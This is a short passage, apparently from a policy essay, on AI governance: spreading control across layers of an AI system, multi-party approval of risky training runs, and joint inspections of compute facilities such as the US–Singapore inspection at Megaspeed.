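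Chatham House argues that an AI system is harder to corrupt if no single actor controls every layer. Sastry and colleagues mention a more ambitious version that would require several parties to approve the riskiest training runs before the chips could run them. That would need technology nobody has proved at scale, and one hostile government could block everyone else's runs. Joint inspections are easier to arrange, and American and Singaporean officials have already carried one out at Megaspeed. If both sides see the same servers and keep their own records, neither has to rely on the other's summary the way Denmark relied on Estonia's.
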